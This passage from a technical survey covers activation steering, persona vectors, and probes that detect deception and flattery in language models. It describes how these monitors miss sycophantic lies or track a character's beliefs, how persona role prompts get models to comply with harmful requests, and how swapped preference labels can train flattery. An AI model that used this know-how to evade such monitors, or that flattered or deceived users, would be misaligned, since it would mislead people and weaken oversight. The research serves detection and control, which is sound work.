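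A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for the trait and for fluency. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with fluency in brackets.

| Trait | Reversed | Unsteered | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.8 (3.8) | 3.6 (4.7) | 4.0 (5.0) |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 (3.4) | 3.5 (4.7) | 4.2 (4.8) |
| Extraversion | 1.5 (4.3) | 2.7 (5.0) | 4.5 (4.9) |
| Agreeableness | 1.3 (3.9) | 4.2 (4.7) | 4.5 (4.7) |
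| Neuroticism | 1.0 (5.0) | 1.6 (4.3) | 4.0 (3.4) |

Reversing each vector lowered its trait's score, but adding and reversing had effects of very different sizes. Reversal lowered agreeableness by 2.9 points, while adding the vector raised it by only 0.3. Adding the neuroticism vector raised that score by 2.4, and reversal lowered it by 0.6. The unsteered model is already agreeable and calm, so it had little room to become more so. For all five traits, the larger change was toward whichever end of the scale was farther from the starting point. Other models show the same limit. Ministral 8B scored 1.0 on neuroticism before steering, so reversal could not lower it. Adding the agreeableness vector to Qwen 14B slightly reduced its agreeableness, from 3.9 to 3.7, while reversal reduced it to 1.8.

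Fluency followed a similar pattern. In Llama, it fell more at the low end for four of the five traits, but for neuroticism it fell more at the high end, where the model had to sound anxious. This suggests that moving away from the model's usual persona does the damage, regardless of the coefficient's sign. The other models fit this pattern less well, and part of the effect may come from the scoring, since the judge could mark down a convincingly careless character for writing carelessly. Bhandari and colleagues also tuned the steering strength to keep average fluency at about 3.5 or above, so the table doesn't show what happens with stronger steering.

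Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar asymmetry in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*. They steered three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters along eight dimensions taken from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as extraverted intuition, a tendency to explore possibilities. Psychologists dispute the theory, but the researchers use it only as a set of labels. They built each vector from the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring of more than 2,100 fictional characters, then had the steered model fill in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

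Subtracting a steering vector has no clear advantage over adding it when changes in score are measured as a share of the room available. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest drop from subtraction averaged 26.4 points, and the largest rise from addition averaged only 6.3. But the unsteered scores averaged 83, which left 17 points of room above and 83 below. As a share of that room, the rise was 38% and the drop 32%. The rise and drop were 24% and 25% for Gemma 3 4B, and 24% and 14% for Qwen3 8B.

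### Subtracting one trait can add another

The Big Five directions also overlap, so reversing one of them changes others. Bhandari and colleagues found that three principal components account for 93% to 96% of the variation among the five directions in the four models they report. If the five directions were unrelated and of equal length, three components would account for 60% of the variation, or 75% if the analysis first subtracted their average.

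*Persona Non Grata* also sets the low pole of a trait by flipping the sign of its direction. In every model tested, the direction for neuroticism pointed partly away from those for conscientiousness and extraversion, so subtracting conscientiousness also pushes the model toward neuroticism. If the cosine between the conscientiousness and neuroticism directions were −0.3, a step of 10 units down the first would include a step of 3 units up the second, and the "careless" persona would be somewhat anxious too. The trait directions have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 in Gemma 3 27B, which seems to suggest little overlap, but an average near zero can hide strong overlaps because positive and negative cosines cancel.

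Zai and colleagues found that what lies opposite a trait can depend on the kind of trait. When they projected their eight vectors onto two dimensions, thinking lay opposite feeling, whether introverted or extraverted. But introverted intuition lay opposite extraverted intuition, and introverted sensing lay opposite extraverted sensing. This is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional projection leaves out most of the space, but it fits the general problem that the negative end of a trait direction may correspond to another trait the researcher never named.

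Some concepts have no single opposite. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures each class of text from the average of all the classes. With $K$ classes, where $\mu_t$ is the average for the target class, $\mu_G$ the average of all the class averages and $\bar\mu_{\text{other}}$ the average of the remaining ones, this gives

$$\mu_t-\mu_G=\frac{K-1}{K}\left(\mu_t-\bar\mu_{\text{other}}\right)$$

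If the classes are six basic emotions, the reverse of the happiness vector points toward a blend of the other five rather than sadness in particular. The method then filters the vector to remove variation shared with other classes. Filtering helps the method promote happiness, but it doesn't make the reversed vector point toward sadness.

Steered personas also differ internally from prompted ones. *Persona Non Grata* compared activations at the layers most relevant to safety and found cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92 between two ways of prompting for a personality, but only 0.11 to 0.20 between prompting and steering. This finding covers steering in general, whether the vector is added or reversed. A model steered to score low on conscientiousness may therefore be in a different internal state from one told to act carelessly, even if both score the same on a questionnaire.

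### Vectors that detect a trait and suppress it

In all these cases, adding the vector tends to strengthen the trait. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors that have the opposite effect. They studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that copy information from one token to another. For each head, they took the average difference between texts with a concept and texts without it, as in ordinary steering. Some of the resulting vectors detected the concept very well, but adding them reduced it and subtracting them increased it. Torop and colleagues call these inverted-steering vectors.

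Detection is measured by the AUC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher along the vector than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUC of 0.97, but the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as the coefficient rose. Subtracting this vector to reduce wealth-seeking would therefore have increased it. The difference between the highest preference score under subtraction and the lowest under addition was 0.5.

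To look for signs of inversion, Torop and colleagues examined the later heads that also detect the concept. Adding an ordinary vector to one head strengthened the concept's signal in these later heads, while adding an inverted vector weakened it, even before the model had written a word of its answer. A score based on this difference separated the two kinds of vector with an AUC of 0.91. They treat the score as a diagnostic and do not claim that it explains the inversion. One possible explanation is that some heads feed a correction, much as warming a thermostat's thermometer cools the room even though the thermometer detects warmth accurately.

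The researchers found inverted vectors for all five concepts they studied, including corrigibility and truthfulness, in all three models. This shows that inverted vectors exist but is weak evidence of how common they are, because the researchers tested many heads and kept the three strongest inverted vectors for each combination of model and concept. Each of these vectors also acted on a single head, while most persona vectors act on the output of a whole layer.

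Even so, the problem affects inference-time intervention, a known steering method that picks the heads that best detect a concept and pushes them all in the same direction. When Torop and colleagues used it to make Gemma 3 12B less truthful, the truthfulness score rose from 0.71 to 0.75. After they flipped the heads that their diagnostic marked as inverted, the score fell to 0.65. Flipping improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%, and all three exceptions were in Qwen. A good detector of a trait is therefore not a reliable guide to which sign will suppress it. Trying both signs on a small set of prompts would reveal most such errors.

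### What the negative end contains

Reversing a steering vector may not produce an opposite, even if the vector has the right sign. Before a language model picks a token, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest case, adding a concept direction changes each logit by a fixed amount, which is positive for words associated with the concept and negative for any word whose own direction happens to point the other way, whether or not it means the opposite. Subtracting the concept direction lowers the logits of the first group and raises those of the second.

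*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in layer of human-readable concepts. Subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" lowered the scores of publishing words but raised those of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints", which are not opposites of publishing in any ordinary sense.

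The effect can be large. Suppose that a concept contributes 2 to the logit of "journal", 0 to "the" and −1.5 to "breakpoints". Subtracting it twice over changes the three logits by −4, 0 and +3. Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, "breakpoints" becomes about 20 times more likely relative to "the". The solution of Madsen and colleagues is to subtract only positive contributions:

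$$\ell_w\;\rightarrow\;\ell_w-s\cdot\max(0,\,a_w)$$

Here $\ell_w$ is the logit of token $w$, $a_w$ is the concept's contribution to it and $s$ is the strength of suppression. At this step, words about publishing become less likely and no token gets a direct boost, so the aim is to remove the concept. The equation relies on Steerling's design. In an ordinary model, a vector added in a middle layer passes through many more layers before it affects the logits, so the promoted tokens are harder to predict, and they won't necessarily form a sensible opposite.

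Training can give the negative direction a clearer meaning. BiPO, the method described earlier that trains only the vector, optimizes for subtracting the vector as well as adding it, so the reversed vector gets its own training signal. Without this training, subtracting the vector relies on the assumption that reversal will work. The result still depends on which replies without the trait are used in training. Reversing a flattery vector should give honest criticism if those replies are honest criticism, and insults if they are insults.

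Reference-free preference steering (RePS), a later method, likewise uses a single objective to train for both promoting and suppressing a concept. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on RePS and describes the data, which pair a reply containing the concept with a concept-neutral reply to the same instruction. Suppression trained on these pairs would lead toward neutral text, because no example shows the opposite trait.

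These methods are much better than simple subtraction at promoting a concept. On AxBench, a benchmark that combines concept strength, relevance and fluency into a score from 0 to 2, plain difference vectors scored 0.297 on Gemma 2 2B and RePS scored 0.756. The successor by Bao and colleagues, which steers only a few tokens of the prompt and learns its coefficient along with its direction, scored 0.803. These results don't show what a reversed persona vector would do, because all three scores are for adding a concept, and most of the concepts are topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that have no opposite.

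### Telling an opposite from absence or damage

Reversing a steering vector is most likely to produce the opposite persona when the pairs contrast two active poles and the unsteered model is far from the target pole. Agreeableness in Llama meets both conditions, and reversing the vector lowered it from 4.2 to 1.3 out of 5. A vector built from opposite pairs to make a model kinder can therefore also elicit unkindness, and this second use may have the larger effect because the model is already kind.

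The trait is more likely to be absent than reversed when the pairs contrast it with neutral text, or when the intervention only removes it, as in Steerling. Researchers who measure only a single score can also mistake absence for an opposite. In the experiments of Zai and colleagues, a score of 50 corresponds to "neither agree nor disagree", and random answers would also average about 50. They tested three models on eight dimensions, and the lowest score they reached was below 50 in only five of the 24 combinations. In the other 19, the model endorsed the trait less than before but did not reject it on balance. The researchers discarded settings at which the model often failed to complete the questionnaire, but a completed questionnaire can still contain arbitrary answers.

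Damage from steering tends to look the same whichever way the vector points. Raj's hallucination vector fits this pattern, since it had the same effect in both directions. Fluent text doesn't rule out damage. When Bao and colleagues steered every token with trained vectors, accuracy on a short set of school mathematics problems fell from 79% to 5.6% in Gemma 2 2B, and from 97% to 6.9% in the much larger Qwen2.5 32B. Steering only a few prompt tokens left accuracy at 50.3% and 79.2%, respectively. These vectors promoted concepts, but a reversed vector of the same length disturbs the activations by the same amount.

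A fair test of a reversed flattery vector would therefore score flattery, harshness and general ability separately, using both positive and negative coefficients.

The more direct way to produce a particular opposite persona is to build a vector from neutral text to that persona. In the two-dimensional example, this vector is (−2, 3), and adding it reaches cruelty exactly. This method requires examples of cruelty, whereas removing flattery requires only flattering and neutral replies.

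## Using opposite pairs to detect personas inside a model

A researcher can measure how far a model's activations already lie along a steering vector, instead of adding the vector to them. This gives a score for how flattering or deceptive the model's current state is, without changing its behaviour. The score could catch things a reader would miss, such as a convincing lie.

### From a difference to a detector

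Let $d$ be the steering vector for flattery, and let $z$ be the average activation over a new reply. The score is the dot product

$$s=\langle z,d\rangle$$

which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If the flattering examples score around 8 and the honest ones around 2, a threshold of 5 is a reasonable start. A lower threshold catches more flattery but also flags more honest replies. The right balance depends on the use, so many papers report the AUC, which doesn't require a threshold.

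A probe learns its direction from labelled examples. The most common kind, logistic regression, computes

$$p=\sigma(\theta\cdot z+b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ until flattering examples get probabilities near 1 and honest ones near 0. A probe can learn to ignore a direction along which both groups vary widely, which simple subtraction cannot do.

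Detection needs closely matched pairs as much as steering does. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a strict design for detecting deception, in which both halves of a pair contain the same factual statement, but one follows an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to be dishonest. The method also discards the activations for the last five tokens, so the probe gets the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the sentence true or false. It has to rely on how the instruction changed the model's state. The probe could still learn to recognise the instruction instead of an intention to deceive.

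Other detectors contrast a behaviour with its absence. In *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka (2025) had a language model label more than 50,000 sentences of reasoning for 20 behaviours, such as stating a legal concern. They computed a difference vector for each behaviour and compared it with a model's activations at each token of its reasoning. On harmless prompts, the score for "flag prompt as harmful" tended to be high for the first few tokens and then fall. They suggest that the model screens every request at the start. If so, the detector is accurate, but an alarm with a fixed threshold would still go off on harmless requests.

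### Detecting a trait and causing it

The best direction for detecting a trait may differ from the best one for producing it. Schouten and Bloem (2025) explain why with a geometric argument in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, and a small example can illustrate it. Suppose each activation consists of only two numbers, and replies differ in flattery and enthusiasm. An honest reply with enthusiasm $c$ is at $(c-1,\,c)$, and a flattering one is at $(c+1,\,c)$.

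The ideal steering vector is (2, 0), because adding it turns any honest reply into a flattering one with the same enthusiasm. It is a poor detector, because its score uses only the first number, which also depends on enthusiasm. An honest reply with an enthusiasm of 3 scores higher than a flattering one with an enthusiasm of −3. The direction (1, −1) detects flattery perfectly, since the first number minus the second is always 1 for flattering replies and −1 for honest ones. But adding (1, −1) to an honest reply makes it flattering and lowers its enthusiasm by 1.

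Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a gap of this kind in a real model. One direction separated truth from falsehood in every kind of data they tested, from logic to insider trading, while others worked for only one kind. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B along each direction and compared its probabilities for a correct and a wrong answer to each of 1,024 factual questions. The specialised directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The effects are small, and the test may have been unfair to the general direction, which came partly from data on sycophancy as well as facts. The result still fits the inverted vectors of Torop and colleagues, which also detected a concept well but failed to promote it.

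### Searching for truth without labels

To label a pair, someone must know which half shows the trait. This is a serious limit for truth, because a model may encode facts that its trainers don't know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth using a statement and its negation, without a label for which is correct.

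The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the answer word no longer separates the two groups. It then trains a probe $p$ to meet a condition that any probability of truth should satisfy:

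$$p(x)+p(\text{not }x)=1$$

A probe that always outputs 0.5 also meets this condition, so the training objective has a second term that rewards confidence. For each pair, the method minimises

$$\big[p(x^{+})-(1-p(x^{-}))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^{+}),\,p(x^{-})\}^2$$

where $x^{+}$ is the "Yes" text and $x^{-}$ the "No" text. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 cost only 0.01. The objective doesn't determine which end of the probe means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues took whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

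CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten data sets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. One test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed at 82.1% or above. CCS seemed to detect what the model represented as true even when the model was imitating someone who got things wrong. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence for this finding comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

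Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can meet the condition by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal. Such a probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 with full confidence, so the probe minimizes the objective without tracking truth.

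This proves that such probes exist but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on film reviews, where the two texts in a pair called a review positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes had learned to tell the two words apart. In another version, the prompt described an expert named Alice, whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a random opinion. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted her wrong answers on new texts about companies.

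This matters for personas because a model that writes many characters has to keep track of what each one believes, and a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. A probe meant to detect what the model knows might therefore detect what its current character believes. The explicit Alice experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe may only detect whether the last word of the text matches the word Alice used. If she said "positive", the "positive" text matches and the "negative" one doesn't, which also satisfies the condition. The experiment shows that the probe missed the sentiment, but it doesn't show that the probe detected a character's beliefs.

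### What later probes found

The consistency term adds little to the probe's accuracy. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on film reviews with both terms and with each term alone. Accuracy was 87% with both, 81% with only the confidence term and 60% with only the consistency term. The consistency term is easy to satisfy along a direction where the activations barely vary, since every probability there is close to 0.5. The confidence term pushes the search toward directions where the activations vary a lot, and in well-matched pairs the intended contrast is often one of these.

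Their own version looks for directions along which the two halves of a pair cancel out relative to how much the activations vary overall. It needs no random starting point and returns a ranked list of directions, each with a number for the strength of the contrast. Having only one large number, rather than several, suggests that the pairs isolate a single feature. On COPA, a data set about everyday causes and effects, CCS had done little better than guessing. The top direction there tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, so the activations did contain the information, but the pairs contrasted pleasantness more strongly than truth.

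*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix CCS by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. This removes whatever distinguishes the groups, such as the words "Banana" and "Shed". The method improved accuracy in several settings, but it depends on the activations being grouped by the unwanted feature.

Probes trained with labels can also learn something narrower than truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for correct answers on one task transferred poorly to others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on early-layer activations from plain statements got the negated versions almost perfectly backwards, though this problem disappeared in the middle layers.

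Sycophantic lies are hard for a general lie detector to catch. Ying and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions, then asked them again as a user who stated their expertise and preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on five other kinds of truth worked well on each other's data but had an AUC of only about 0.55 on these lies. A probe trained on all the data did well on every kind, so poor transfer between two tasks doesn't prove that they share no direction. Post-training seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the post-trained version.

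One response is to build the detector from characters instead of statements. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had two small Llama models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The first principal component of the characters' average activations separated the two groups cleanly, and the default assistant lay near the honest group. The deceptive characters were more spread out, which suggests that deception covers a wider range of personas than honesty. Probes that used only the first three components transferred better between most pairs of data sets than probes on the full activations, though some did worse on the data they were trained on.

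Their sycophancy detector uses a less clear opposite. Mahadik and Skapars contrasted flatterers with a critic, a sceptic, a contrarian, a blunt adviser and a "tough love" mentor, so the detector could score a harsh reply as very unsycophantic. The sycophancy data sets also fell into two clusters, and ordinary probes transferred poorly between them. Some test sets had only 22 to 40 examples, so individual scores are rough.

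### The Assistant Axis

A detector for deception or flattery can miss an unwanted persona that nobody thought to name. Lu and colleagues avoid this by contrasting the default assistant with many other characters at once. They collected up to 1,200 replies for each of their 275 roles and kept those in which the model was fully in character. The Assistant Axis is

$$v=a_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}a_r$$

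where $a_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation for ordinary replies, $a_r$ the average for role $r$, and $R$ the number of roles. In one of the models, traits near the assistant end include "transparent" and "grounded", while "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" are near the other.

The axis detects when a model leaves its usual character. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, three models stayed in the assistant range, but they drifted away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature. The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect prediction) but not its change since the previous turn (0.10). The position therefore depends more on what the user has just written than on gradual movement, which makes "drift" a slightly misleading word. A model can also move back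 toward the assistant. Qwen 3 32B did so when it had adopted the role of an insider-trading broker and the user then asked for practical explanations. Afterward, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

However, distance from the assistant only moderately predicts harm. Lu and colleagues assigned a role in one turn, asked a harmful question in the next, and found a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 between distance along the axis and the rate of harmful answers. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. An alarm based on the axis would flag both roles, so it can't replace a detector for a particular bad trait.

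The same researchers also used the axis to hold models in place, with a method they call activation capping:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed along that axis. If $\tau$ is 5, an activation at 7 stays there, and one at 3 moves up to 5. Ordinary steering would move both by the same amount.

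They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no overall loss on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them succeeding. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it would on new ones. As a separate check, they replayed longer conversations. Without capping, Qwen told a user with growing delusions about AI consciousness, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it responded more cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour.

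*ContextEcho* (2026) reports substantial drift in some models during long coding sessions, whereas the models Lu and colleagues studied stayed close to the assistant when coding. The results may not conflict, because *ContextEcho* used much longer sessions, covered 23 frontier models and had judges score the text instead of measuring activations. It also found the drift mainly in how models described themselves and in their tone. A single reminder of the intended persona largely restored it.

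### Do opposite personas use different weights?

Activations show the state a model is in, but not whether opposite personas depend on different parts of the model. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at the weights, the parameters that multiply activations as they pass through a layer. Without any training, their method keeps the weights that matter most for a persona and sets the rest to zero. The ordinary version ranks weights by multiplying the size of each one by the average activity of its input on texts that show the persona.

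For opposed personas, they added contrastive pruning, which ranks weights by how differently they behave under the two. One version uses the score

$$S_{ij}=|w_{ij}|\cdot\phi\left(\frac{\mu_{ij}^{+}-\mu_{ij}^{-}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{ij}^{+}+\sigma_{ij}^{-}}+\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, the $\mu$ terms are average activity under each persona, and the $\sigma$ terms are the variances. The function $\phi$ favours positive differences, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A large weight therefore scores low if its input is equally active in both personas.

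Ye and colleagues contrasted power-seeking with power-rejecting personas, and wealth-seeking with wealth-rejecting ones. The table shows how often, in percent, the model picked the answer that fits the persona. Wanda and Sparse are existing pruning methods, and each arrow shows the change from the ordinary version to the contrastive one.

| Model and test | Prompting | Wanda | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
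| Llama 2 13B, power | 41.0 | 51.5 → 54.0 | 52.0 → 56.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, wealth | 44.0 | 54.5 → 66.0 | 58.5 → 64.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, power | 45.5 | 57.0 → 58.5 | 59.5 → 60.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, wealth | 47.5 | 64.0 → 69.5 | 65.5 → 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, power | 44.5 | 54.5 → 57.5 | 55.5 → 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, wealth | 46.0 | 60.0 → 66.0 | 62.5 → 67.5 |

Contrastive pruning helped in all 12 comparisons, so the benefit is probably real, but it ranges from 0.5 to 11.5 points and never exceeds 4.5 on the power test. Every score is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests that each test has 200 questions and that a one-point gain means two more correct answers. Each question offers one answer that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite, so guessing should score about 50%, and most of the power scores are not far above that.

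The gains also don't seem to depend on the personas being opposites. In Llama 3 8B, contrasting power-seeking with wealth-seeking, a related trait, improved the scores by 2.5 to 5.5 points, while contrasting each trait with its opposite improved them by 0.5 to 5.5 points.

This method finds separate weights for opposite personas partly because, after choosing weights for the "seeking" persona, it excludes them from the "rejecting" one. The overlap that Ye and colleagues report for these data sets is between power-seeking and wealth-seeking, so it doesn't show how much the opposite personas would overlap without this rule.

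Their experiments with Myers–Briggs types, a popular but scientifically weak way of sorting people on four either-or dimensions, give better evidence. The masks (the records of which weights to keep) for opposite ends of a dimension differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average, so introverted and extraverted versions of a model kept nearly the same weights. This suggests that opposite personas share much of their machinery, though much of it is presumably needed to write any sentence. The small differences can still matter. In a model pruned to a type that prefers "perceiving" to "judging", restoring a single weight matrix in an early layer changed the questionnaire result from 15–4 in favour of perceiving to 13–6 in favour of judging.

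*Many Are My Names* (2026) also suggests that a model may use at least some of the same machinery to separate the assistant from a story as to separate it from a character it plays. The study steered individual sparse-autoencoder features that shift a model between assistant-like text and narrative, and measured the effect along a direction from role-play to assistant. Features active during role-play moved the model along this direction, and features nearly inactive in the assistant's replies moved it the same way. However, the study compares the assistant with other characters rather than comparing two opposite traits.

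## How preference training uses the rejected answer

Unlike a steering vector, preference training changes the model's parameters, so its effects persist in every later conversation. To train a model not to flatter, a developer could use honest criticism of the weak short story as the chosen response and lavish praise as the rejected one.

### The Bradley-Terry model and DPO

A rater who picks the better of two answers gives a ranking but no score. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects rankings to scores. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

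$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. If honest criticism has a reward of 2 and flattery a reward of 1, raters pick the criticism about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference counts.

The older way to use such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It fits a separate reward model to the raters' choices, then trains the language model to maximise

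$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the model's own answers. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the same answers, so it grows as the model drifts away from the copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. The best possible model under this objective is

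$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential is never zero, so any answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes this point about bad outputs: with a KL penalty, even the best model still has some probability of producing them if the reference model did.

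Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Solving the last formula for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's cancels that term and leaves a loss that depends only on each answer's log-ratio,

$$\Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

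which measures how much training has changed the probability of the answer. A log-ratio of 0 means no change, +2 means about 7.4 times as likely, and −3 means about a twentieth as likely. For a chosen answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser), the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

DPO averages this loss over all the pairs and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it. The whole expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin.

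Swapping the labels of a pair changes the sign of its margin. A model with a margin of 0.5 has a loss of 0.47. With the labels swapped, the margin is −0.5 and the loss is 0.97, so training would push the model in the opposite direction. For the best possible model, the swap replaces $r$ with $-r$. A data set made to train a model not to flatter can therefore be used to train it to flatter by swapping the labels, without writing any new examples.

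Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this reversal on the number of bold section headings in a model's answers. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. With the labels swapped, it averaged 1.1. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average hardly changed (6.1). The labels therefore determined whether the number rose or fell, although neither result was close to the two or three headings in the examples. A persona involves many features at once, so this experiment doesn't show that swapped labels would produce a believable one.

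### The same loss with a less likely chosen answer

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so very different outcomes can have the same loss. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the model initially answers the story's author with honest criticism 10% of the time, flattery 20% of the time and something else 70% of the time. For simplicity, the honest criticism and the flattery are each a single fixed answer.

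| | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of honest criticism (chosen) | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| Log-ratio of flattery (rejected) | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Probability of honest criticism | 10% | 74% | 4% |
| Probability of flattery | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Probability of anything else | 70% | 25% | 96% |

Outcome A is what the developer wanted. In outcome B, honest criticism has become less likely too, and almost all the probability has moved to answers that are neither flattery nor honest criticism. These could be neutral remarks, insults or nonsense, since the loss doesn't distinguish among them. A test that only counted flattering replies would rank outcome B higher.

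In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers. This can be harmless, for example if the probability moves to a paraphrase of the chosen answer, but the probability can also move to an answer with the opposite meaning. In their simplest experiments, they trained a model on a single pair of one-word answers to a prompt that asked it to agree or disagree with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

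The explanation resembles the problem with reversed steering vectors. Each token has an output vector, and the model computes the token's logit by multiplying that vector with its last activation. DPO pushes the activation along the difference between the two answers' output vectors. Suppose these vectors have two numbers, with "Yes" at (3, 0), "No" at (−3, 0) and "Never" at (−4, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1). Adding this difference to the activation changes the logit of "Yes" by +3, "No" by −3 and "Never" by −5. The logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the logit of "Yes" rises relative to both. This happens because the subtraction cancelled most of what "No" and "Never" share as negative answers. The full update also changes the output vectors themselves, which raises the logit of "No", so the result depends on which effect is larger.

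The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, and when only one of the two was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most of the rejected answers were harmless and the training mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. The training was meant to suppress harmful answers, but the model's refusal rate on these requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

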